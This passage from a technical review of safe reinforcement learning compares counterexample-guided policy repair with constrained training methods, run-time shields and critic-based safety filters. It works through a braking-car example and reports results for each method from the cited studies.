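| Car-Goal | Dangerous episodes in 100 | 8 | 77 | 69 | 47 |
| Car-Goal | Return | 7.5 | 18.6 | 12.5 | 11.0 |

The gap between average and per-episode safety was clearest for PPO-Lagrangian on Car-Goal, which met the 10% limit on average but exceeded it in 47 of 100 test episodes. Feasible Actor-Critic had far fewer dangerous episodes, but its return was the lowest on both tasks. It also falls short of the safety that repair aims for, because a 1,000-step episode with 100 unsafe actions still meets the limit.

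The paper also contains a theorem that the best policy under state-wise limits earns at least as much return as the best policy under an expected-cost limit. Another theorem shows that, if all initial states are feasible, every policy that meets the state-wise limits also meets the expected-cost limit, so the best state-wise policy can at most tie. The claim that it does tie relies on convexity assumptions that neural networks don't satisfy in general. Feasible Actor-Critic did earn the most return in three easier tasks with a speed limit, most likely because its learning algorithm reuses old data and the baselines' algorithms don't.

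Ma, Guan and colleagues acknowledge that their training oscillates. Zhang, Yang and colleagues attribute the worst of this oscillation to the multiplier network. A high multiplier near a hazard also raises the multipliers of nearby safe states, and when the policy stops visiting a dangerous region, the network can lose the penalty it had learned there. This loss resembles the cycle that Boetius and Leue warn about for safety critics. Zhang, Yang and colleagues add a quadratic penalty, which takes effect as soon as a violation occurs, and train the network towards an explicit target value for each state instead of following the gradient. In their experiments, this improved both safety and return over existing methods.

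### Separate rules for safe and unsafe states

Feasible Policy Iteration, from Yang and colleagues, avoids multipliers altogether. For each state it computes

$$F(s) = \gamma^{N(s)},$$

where $N(s)$ is the number of steps until the current policy first violates the constraint. If the policy never does, $F(s) = 0$. The method then updates the policy by two different rules. Where $F$ is zero, it maximises return, using only actions that keep the system in the region where $F$ is zero. Everywhere else it ignores return and minimises $F$.

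With the car's threshold at 20 m, the states at 34 m and 24 m both lead to a crash, so the first update makes the car brake in both, which makes them safe. The second update can let the car keep rolling at 34 m again if this raises the return, because the policy now brakes in time at 24 m. A repair that only added caution would keep the needless braking at 34 m.

For finite deterministic problems with exact calculations, Yang and colleagues prove that the safe region never shrinks and converges to the maximum feasible region, and that return within the safe region never falls. The neural version, FPI-SAC, is less strict because it treats a state as safe if the predicted $F$ is below 0.1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this includes any state whose first violation is at least 230 steps away.

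Each policy was tested from a grid of feasible initial states. In the table, a return of 0 matches that of a near-optimal safe controller, and −1 matches that of a random policy. The share of initial states from which the policy was unsafe is in brackets.

| Task | Near-optimal controller without constraints | FPI-SAC | SAC-Lagrangian | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a car | 0.49 (21%) | −0.01 (0%) | −0.20 (0%) | 0.17 (4%) |
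| Lane keeping | 0.17 (43%) | −0.25 (0%) | −0.22 (0%) | −17.56 (100%) |
| Pendulum | 1.14 (17%) | −0.10 (0%) | −0.59 (0%) | −0.04 (0%) |
| Quadrotor | 0.03 (100%) | −0.03 (0%) | −5.81 (9%) | −0.06 (0%) |

The first column of results approximates how much return is lost by requiring safety. This loss is almost zero for the quadrotor, but for the pendulum it exceeds the difference in return between a random policy and the safe controller. FPI-SAC's shortfall is much smaller than this loss in two tasks, about equal to it for the quadrotor, and larger in lane keeping. CPO's result for car following resembles that of the 24.5 m threshold, with a few unsafe starts and more return than the safe controller.

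Of the five learning methods tested, only FPI-SAC had no violations on any task. This is good evidence that it handles ordinary starting states, but the grids of starting states used for testing were coarse. In three tasks, the percentages fit grids of only 23 or 24 starts (4.17%, for example, is one in 24). A few dozen tests can easily miss the rare failures that repair is meant to find.

### Steps that improve return and safety together

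*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* presents CCPO, which measures risk with a graded version of $F$ that counts severe violations more than slight ones. At each update, CCPO calculates two directions for the policy's parameters, one that raises return and one that lowers average risk over the initial states. If the two conflict, it removes from each the part that opposes the other and adds the remainders. With exact gradients and a small enough step, the combined update provably increases return and reduces risk.

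Such an update exists only while the policy can still improve in both return and risk. The braking example has a single parameter, and the direction that reduces risk is exactly opposite to the one that increases return. CCPO then follows only the risk direction and raises the threshold towards 25 m. Once the risk gradient vanishes, it follows the return direction and lowers the threshold again, so training could stop slightly below 25 m. The theorem also concerns average risk, which can fall while the risk from a particular starting state rises.

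In the braking comparison with 15 initial states, the cost of CCPO's policy was on average 1.05% above the optimum, compared with 39.44% for CPO, the only other method that was safe from all 15 states. The table shows the violation rate and the return late in training on four harder tasks from Safety Gymnasium. Feasible region iteration (FRI) is an earlier method that also learns where a policy is safe.

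| Task | CCPO | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | FRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 4.9%, 23.7 | 50.2%, 22.4 | 46.5%, 19.3 | 4.8%, 18.1 |
| CarGoal | 0.5%, 28.6 | 46.9%, 12.7 | 48.5%, 25.8 | 6.6%, 30.7 |
| DoggoGoal | 0.3%, 25.1 | 4.8%, 25.7 | 3.3%, 21.9 | 8.3%, 10.1 |
| RacecarGoal | 4.5%, 13.9 | 26.1%, 17.7 | 17.6%, 3.3 | 83.6%, 25.9 |

On PointGoal and CarGoal, CCPO had fewer violations and higher return than the two classic methods, so those methods were losing return for reasons unrelated to safety. On RacecarGoal there was a trade-off, as CPO earned more return than CCPO but had nearly six times its violation rate. No method reached zero violations on any of the four tasks, so even the best of these policies leave violations for a repair method to correct.

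### Repair on equal terms

Repair is also constrained optimisation, with one constraint per known counterexample. One of the two solvers that Boetius and Leue suggest is the same multiplier method. Repair differs from constrained training in where the policy starts and which initial states the constraints cover.

In a Lagrangian method with one multiplier, a start that occurs once in ten million episodes has one ten-millionth of the weight in $J_C$. Giving each state its own multiplier solves only part of this problem, because training must still sample that state or a similar one to change its multiplier. Repair deliberately searches for failing starts and, once it finds one, applies its constraint at every update, however rare the start is. Repair should therefore have its biggest advantage where failures are rare.

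None of the neural-network methods above comes with a proof that the finished policy is safe from every initial state. Repair provides one if the loop ends and a verifier did the last search for counterexamples. However, the proof comes from the verifier, and a developer could run the same verifier on a policy from CCPO or FPI-SAC. Repair adds a way to continue when that check fails.

Constrained methods need only episodes and a cost signal. Boetius and Leue assume a simulator in which crashes do no harm, and their full repair loop also needs a falsifier or verifier. They note that a developer without either tool could still repair a policy whenever someone observes unsafe behaviour, but there would then be no assurance that the policy is safe from other starting states.

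In theory, each multiplier update in a Lagrangian method requires solving a whole reinforcement-learning problem first, so Yang and colleagues expect these methods to converge far more slowly than ordinary training. Practical versions alternate small updates to the policy and the multiplier, which causes oscillation. Repair adds to the original training, but the retraining can be short. Ten rounds of VESPA on CartPole take a million simulator steps, 2% of the 50 million used to train the original policies, not counting verification.

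Repair and constrained optimisation would earn the same return if both found the best policy that is safe from every starting state, but they can fall short of it for different reasons. A constraint can obstruct learning early on, because CPO works only on reducing cost when it can't find a policy within the limit. Yang and colleagues blame this for overcautious policies. Repair avoids that problem by beginning with a policy that already does its task, but that policy may use a strategy that is hard to make safe. Training with the constraint from the beginning could have produced a different strategy. Any comparison of return also has to hold safety fixed, since the 24.5 m threshold earns more than the safe one only because some cars crash.

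None of these studies compares counterexample-guided repair with CPO, a Lagrangian method or a state-wise method on the same task, though such a comparison may exist elsewhere. The closest evidence comes from Gangopadhyay and Dasgupta, who found that new policies trained with a safety penalty, which amounts to a constant Lagrange multiplier, had about as many counterexamples as the originals. This suggests that a penalty on ordinary episodes isn't enough to protect a policy against a search for the worst starting states. It doesn't show how a method with an adaptive multiplier, or one like CCPO, would have done.

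## How does repair compare with shielding?

Repair, like constrained training, changes the policy, whereas a shield leaves the policy unchanged and checks each action at run time, replacing any that could lead to an unsafe state. A shield can therefore protect an unrepaired policy, but it must run whenever the policy does, and its model of the environment must be correct.

### How does a shield work?

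Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, build a shield in four steps.

1. Write a finite, abstract model of the environment. It can leave out everything that doesn't affect safety, but it has to allow every safety-relevant behaviour that the real environment can show.
2. Treat the model as a game. In each turn, one player chooses an action and the other chooses any outcome that the model allows. The second player wins by reaching an unsafe state.
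3. Compute the winning region $W$, which contains the states from which the first player can avoid unsafe states forever, whatever the outcomes.
4. At run time, allow an action only if all its possible outcomes lie in $W$. Replace any other action with an allowed one.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 review, explains how to compute $W$ by working backwards from a list of the unsafe states. The computation repeatedly adds every state from which each action can lead to a state already on the list. When there are no more states to add, $W$ is the set of all states not on the list.

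For the braking car, the first round adds gaps under 10 m at 10 m/s and gaps under 5 m at 5 m/s. The second round adds gaps from 10 m to just under 15 m at 10 m/s, because braking there leaves less than 5 m at 5 m/s. The third round adds nothing. At 10 m/s, the winning region therefore begins at a gap of 15 m, and the shield lets the car go another second without braking only if the gap is at least 25 m.

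Looking ahead like this matters most when actions have lasting effects. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' examples, a valve lets up to 2 litres per second into a 100-litre tank and, once opened, must stay open for at least three seconds. The shield blocks opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield blocks an action only if some environment that fits the model could then cause a safety violation. A coarse model fits many environments, so the shield blocks more actions than the real environment requires. An incorrect model is worse, because if the real environment does something the model rules out, the safety game used to compute the shield counts as won, and the shield allows every action from then on.

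### What does a shield cost the braking car?

The table shows the policy with a 20 m threshold under shields built for different braking distances. The true braking distance is 15 m. As before, the return is the number of metres travelled, including any past the wall.

| Braking distance in the shield's model | Shield brakes at 10 m/s if the gap is under | Mean return | Share of starts that crash |
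|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | – | 35 | half |
| 13 m | 23 m | 32 | a fifth |
| 15 m | 25 m | 30 | none |
| 20 m | 30 m | 25 | none |

With the right model, the shield gives the same return as repairing the threshold to 25 m. It intervenes only for cars that would otherwise crash, and the others still travel 35 m. If the model's braking distance is 20 m, cars that start between 35 and 40 m also lose 10 m each, although they were never in danger. If it is 13 m, the shield saves the cars that start between 30 and 33 m, but those that start between 33 and 35 m still hit the wall.

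### Training with a shield or adding one afterwards

A developer can add a shield to a finished policy or use one throughout training. The policy can adapt to the shield only in the second case.

Suppose a policy in the braking example trains under the correct shield and learns never to brake. The shield brakes only when it has to. A car that starts at 32 m slows to 5 m/s between 22 and 12 m, rolls on to 7 m and stops 2 m from the wall. The mean return is 32.5, compared with 30 for the repaired threshold. No safe policy can do better, because the car always travels a multiple of 5 m before it stops. But this policy crashes every time if the shield is removed.

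Alshiekh and colleagues consider two ways to learn from an action that the shield replaces. If the rejected action receives the same reward as its replacement, the policy does not learn to avoid it. A penalty discourages the rejected action, but the trained policy may still choose it in some states. Both approaches therefore require keeping the shield after training.

In the shielding experiments, shielded training did at least as well as ordinary training. In a water tank task, both reached an optimal policy, but the shielded versions reached it much sooner. In the submarine game Seaquest, shielding prevented violations without changing the score. The shield's design also mattered. In one grid world, the only version that found the best route let the policy rank three actions, executed the highest-ranked safe one, and did not penalize the policy for corrections.

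Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared three ways of enforcing safe actions:

- **Replacement** swaps an unsafe action for a safe one, which may have nothing to do with the original.
- **Projection** uses the safe action closest to the original.
- **Masking** lets the policy choose only from the safe actions.

The three shielding methods were tested on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, with five learning algorithms and ten random seeds for each. All three were safe throughout, while the unshielded policies still had violations after their training had converged. On the quadrotor, replacement with a random safe action gave the highest average return and needed the fewest interventions, although projection changes the action less. Penalising the policy for each intervention raised the return further, to above the unshielded average. Part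 of that advantage may come from faster learning, since some of the unshielded algorithms learned slowly.

These experiments show that training a policy with a shield need not lower its return, but not what happens when a shield starts replacing some of a policy's actions only after training.

A stricter shield can lower return. In a demonstration from *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a drone delivers a package while wind may blow it towards buildings. A shield that allowed no risk forced the drone to fly all the way around a building, which lowered its final reward. Shields that allowed a collision risk of 3% or 5% let it fly between the buildings, slightly farther from the walls, and it earned more reward than with the strict shield or with none. But a shield that allows some risk checks each decision separately and does not count risks the drone has already taken, so the total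 risk of a flight can exceed the limit.

### Shielding only where verification fails

Checking every action takes computing time. Corsi, Amir and colleagues measured how much on two navigation tasks in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024). For each task, they trained over 250 policies and selected the five best. In the simpler task, Particle World, none of the five collided in 100 random trials, but a verifier found inputs for each policy on which it acted unsafely.

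In further tests, the five policies had collision rates of 0.21 to 0.62% without a shield and no collisions with a full shield. The shield replaced fewer than 9% of actions on average, but each episode required 31 to 40 times as much computation.

Corsi and colleagues reduced the shield's computation by running it only where the policy might need it. Their method first uses sampling to divide the policy's inputs into regions that look safe and regions that contain failures. A verifier then checks the apparently safe regions and reclassifies any in which it finds a failure. This can leave tens of thousands of small unsafe regions, about 60,000 in Particle World, so the method merges neighbouring ones to speed up lookup. The merged regions can include some safe inputs, so the shield sometimes runs unnecessarily, but this doesn't weaken the guarantee.

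| Task | Time with the shield active | Cost of a full shield | Cost of the guided shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particle World | 29–45% | 31–40 times | 13–22 times |
| Mapless Navigation | 1–62% | 4.4–4.8 times | 1.5–3.6 times |

The overhead is relative to running the policy alone. In Mapless Navigation, Corsi and colleagues skipped formal verification to save time, so the guarantee there is only probabilistic. The safety rules also don't cover obstacles that lie between two of the robot's laser beams.

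Corsi and colleagues measured collisions, interventions and computing time, but not return. The guided shield should get about the same return as the full one, since it switches off only where the policy's own action already satisfies the rules. It is less clear whether either shield lowers return. Corsi and colleagues warn that the replacement action may not be the best safe one. The shield also intervened far more often than the policies had collided without it, possibly because a robot at a wall keeps proposing the same blocked move, which would keep it safe but prevent it from making progress.

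A repair method also needs to know which regions fail verification. Each repair that passed verification would shrink the area the shield has to cover. Corsi and colleagues propose using their method during training to make policies more robust, but they haven't tested this.

### What if the shield's assumptions fail?

A shield may have no safe action available once the environment departs from its model. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a mine pump. The pump must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, because running it then could cause an explosion. The original shield relies on the assumption that high water and methane never occur together. When they do, no action obeys both rules.

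This shield adapts while the system is running. A monitor compares each event with the written assumptions. If an event violates one, the method weakens that assumption enough to allow the event, then checks whether a shield can still enforce all the rules. If none can, it weakens the rules as little as possible and computes a new shield. For the mine, the new rule is to pump when the water is high and there is no methane.

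The new shield also has to keep the task achievable. Georgescu and colleagues include goals that the system must be able to reach repeatedly, such as clearing high water, and the shield blocks any action that would make such a goal permanently unreachable. An ordinary safety shield could keep the system safe but leave it unable to finish its task.

The table shows results for the mine after training, when high water and methane could occur together. An episode counts as compliant if it satisfies the weakened rules throughout.

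| Controller | Mean return | Compliant episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy, no shield | −672 | 0% |
| Learned policy, fixed shield for both rules | −747 | 0% |
| Learned policy, adaptive shield | −765 | 100% |
| Fixed controller for the weakened rules | −1,018 | 100% |

The adaptive shield lowered return by about 93 points compared with no shield, but the fixed shield lowered it by nearly as much and no longer prevented violations. The hand-specified controller followed the same weakened rules as the adaptive shield but got a much lower return, so learning within a shield was better than replacing the policy.

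In Georgescu and colleagues' version of Seaquest, the submarine's oxygen began to run out twice as fast partway through an episode. With the fixed shield, the submarine ran out of oxygen in every test episode and scored nothing. The adaptive shield prevented this in every episode, but the mean score fell from 225 in training to 59. They suggest that rewards were harder to collect with less oxygen and that the policy had memorised a route for the old conditions. Restoring the return may therefore require retraining the policy, even when the shield adapts perfectly.

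Adaptation has two limits. It begins only after something unexpected has happened, which is too late if that event is itself a disaster. Also, when the method weakens a rule, the guarantee covers less than before. In the mine example, the weakened rule allows the water to stay high for as long as methane is present.

### Filters that use a learned critic

Building a formal shield is hard for a robot with dozens of joints, because the model has too many states. A learned safety critic can take the model's place. *FAITH*, from Zhang and colleagues, does this with four networks:

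- The **task policy** proposes an action.
- The **filter** corrects it if necessary.
- The **safety critic** predicts how safe an action is.
- The **backup policy** looks for the safest action in each state.

Only the task policy and the filter run after training. With the sign convention used so far, the critic approximates

$$Q(s,a) = \min\big\{c(s),\ \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big\},$$

the best safety value that is still achievable after action $a$. Repair needs the value under the policy's own later actions, but a filter can override those actions, so the maximum is appropriate here. With a 20 m threshold, a filter that used the policy's own value would brake the car at 34 m, although braking a second later would be enough.

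For a proposed action $a$, the filter learns to output an action $\hat a$ that minimises

$$\|\hat a - a\|^2 + \lambda \max\{0,\ \delta - Q(s,\hat a)\},$$

where $\delta$ is a safety margin. The first term keeps the correction small, and the second penalises actions that the critic rates below the margin. The weight $\lambda$ grows during training until safety dominates. If no action reaches the margin, the same formula favours the least harmful one, so the method needs no separate emergency mode.

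The task policy's actions pass through the filter, and the policy trains only on the task reward. Zhang and colleagues show that, from every feasible state, the best return achievable with a perfect filter equals the best return of any safe policy. Their learned filter is imperfect, and they state that it does not formally guarantee safety or optimality.

*FAITH* first tests its method on an object that must stay within 1 m of a central point but earns the most reward 2 m away. The method was safe from every feasible start, with a return of −220.6, compared with −219.4 for the mathematically optimal controller. From infeasible starts, its worst violation was on average as small as the optimal controller's.

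The hardest tests used a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints that had to stay out of areas where people might be. The robot followed walking commands in both tasks, and in one it was also pushed at the start. The comparison filter adjusts the robot's walking speed and direction using a much simpler model of its movement.

| Method | Walking: safe episodes | Walking: return | Push: safe episodes | Push: return |
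|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80.37% | 2,428 | 21.53% | 123 |
| Simple-model filter, strictest | 99.95% | 2,094 | 84.52% | 116 |
| Simple-model filter, stricter | 99.95% | 2,182 | 83.35% | 116 |
| Simple-model filter, looser | 99.71% | 2,362 | 78.56% | 117 |
| *FAITH* | 99.95% | 2,365 | 85.45% | 80 |

In the walking task, *FAITH* kept 97% of the unfiltered return and earned 8% more than the best filter with the same safety rate. It had only about 10 fewer unsafe episodes in 4,096 than the looser filter. In the push task, *FAITH* was less than one percentage point safer than the strictest filter, which could be due to chance, and its return was 31% lower. The robot had learned to fall away from the protected area when a push was too strong. Falling didn't count as unsafe, but a fallen robot earns little reward. Falling away is a reasonable choice if the area contains a person.

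Another experiment suggests that a filter can lower the return of a policy that hasn't trained with it. In a task where a simulated car drives in circles, *FAITH* achieved a return of 19.2 with no unsafe episodes. When the task policy trained without the filter, the return fell to 9.0 and 1.6% of episodes were unsafe. The filter in this version also learned from a less cautious policy's data, so the policy's lack of training with the filter may not explain the whole loss. Training a new policy with an already trained filter brought the return back up to 18.5, so one filter can work for several policies.

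Earlier critic-based methods, such as SQRL and Recovery RL, also filter actions at run time. All of these filters repeat their critic's errors. If the critic wrongly rates rolling on at 24 m as safe, the filter allows it and the car crashes. Boetius and Leue's algorithm guards against such errors by simulating every known counterexample before it accepts the policy. Filters can retain old failures in their training data, as *FAITH* does, but nothing checks the critic's rating before an action takes effect.

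### Repair or shield?

| | Repaired policy | Formal shield | Critic-based filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | For one policy and its initial states, if a verifier did the last search | For any policy that starts in the winning region | None |
| Runs at deployment | The policy | The policy and the shield | The policy and the filter |
| If the model or critic is wrong | The proof may not hold | The shield may allow crashes or block safe actions | The filter may allow crashes or block safe actions |
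| Where return is lost | Possibly from every start after retraining, mainly near the faults after local repair | Wherever the shield intervenes | Wherever the filter intervenes |

A shield's guarantee still holds when the policy changes, whereas a repaired policy needs a new proof after any further training. But a shield has to cover every state that any policy might reach, while a verifier only has to check the states that one policy can reach. Proving a repaired policy safe can therefore be feasible when building a full shield is not.

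The guarantees from repair and shielding both depend on a correct model. A repaired policy runs unmonitored at deployment, so an outdated model may go unnoticed until an accident. A shield already observes every state and action, which makes it easier to add a monitor like the one Georgescu and colleagues use.

Repair can preserve more of the return than shielding. A shield corrects one action at a time, so a policy trained without it may head for the same blocked passage in every episode. A repaired policy can learn another route. A policy trained through the shield can do the same, but it may be dangerous without the shield. If either method corrects too cautiously, it also lowers the return from starts that were already safe.

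ReachECO, the local repair method from Kresse and colleagues, lies between repair and shielding. It finds corrections with a search much like a shield's safety game, and its patch overrides actions as a shield does. But the patch is part of the policy and needs no model or search at run time.

A developer can also use both methods together. Repair may take many rounds and may never finish, but a shield can protect the policy in the meantime. Each intervention marks a state in which the policy was about to make a mistake. If the braking shield intervenes at 24 m, the developer can simulate the start at 34 m without the shield, confirm the crash and add this start to the list of counterexamples. Once the repaired policy is proved permanently safe, a shield built from the same model should never intervene from the verified starts. If it does, either the real system differs from the model or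 one of the two tools contains an error.
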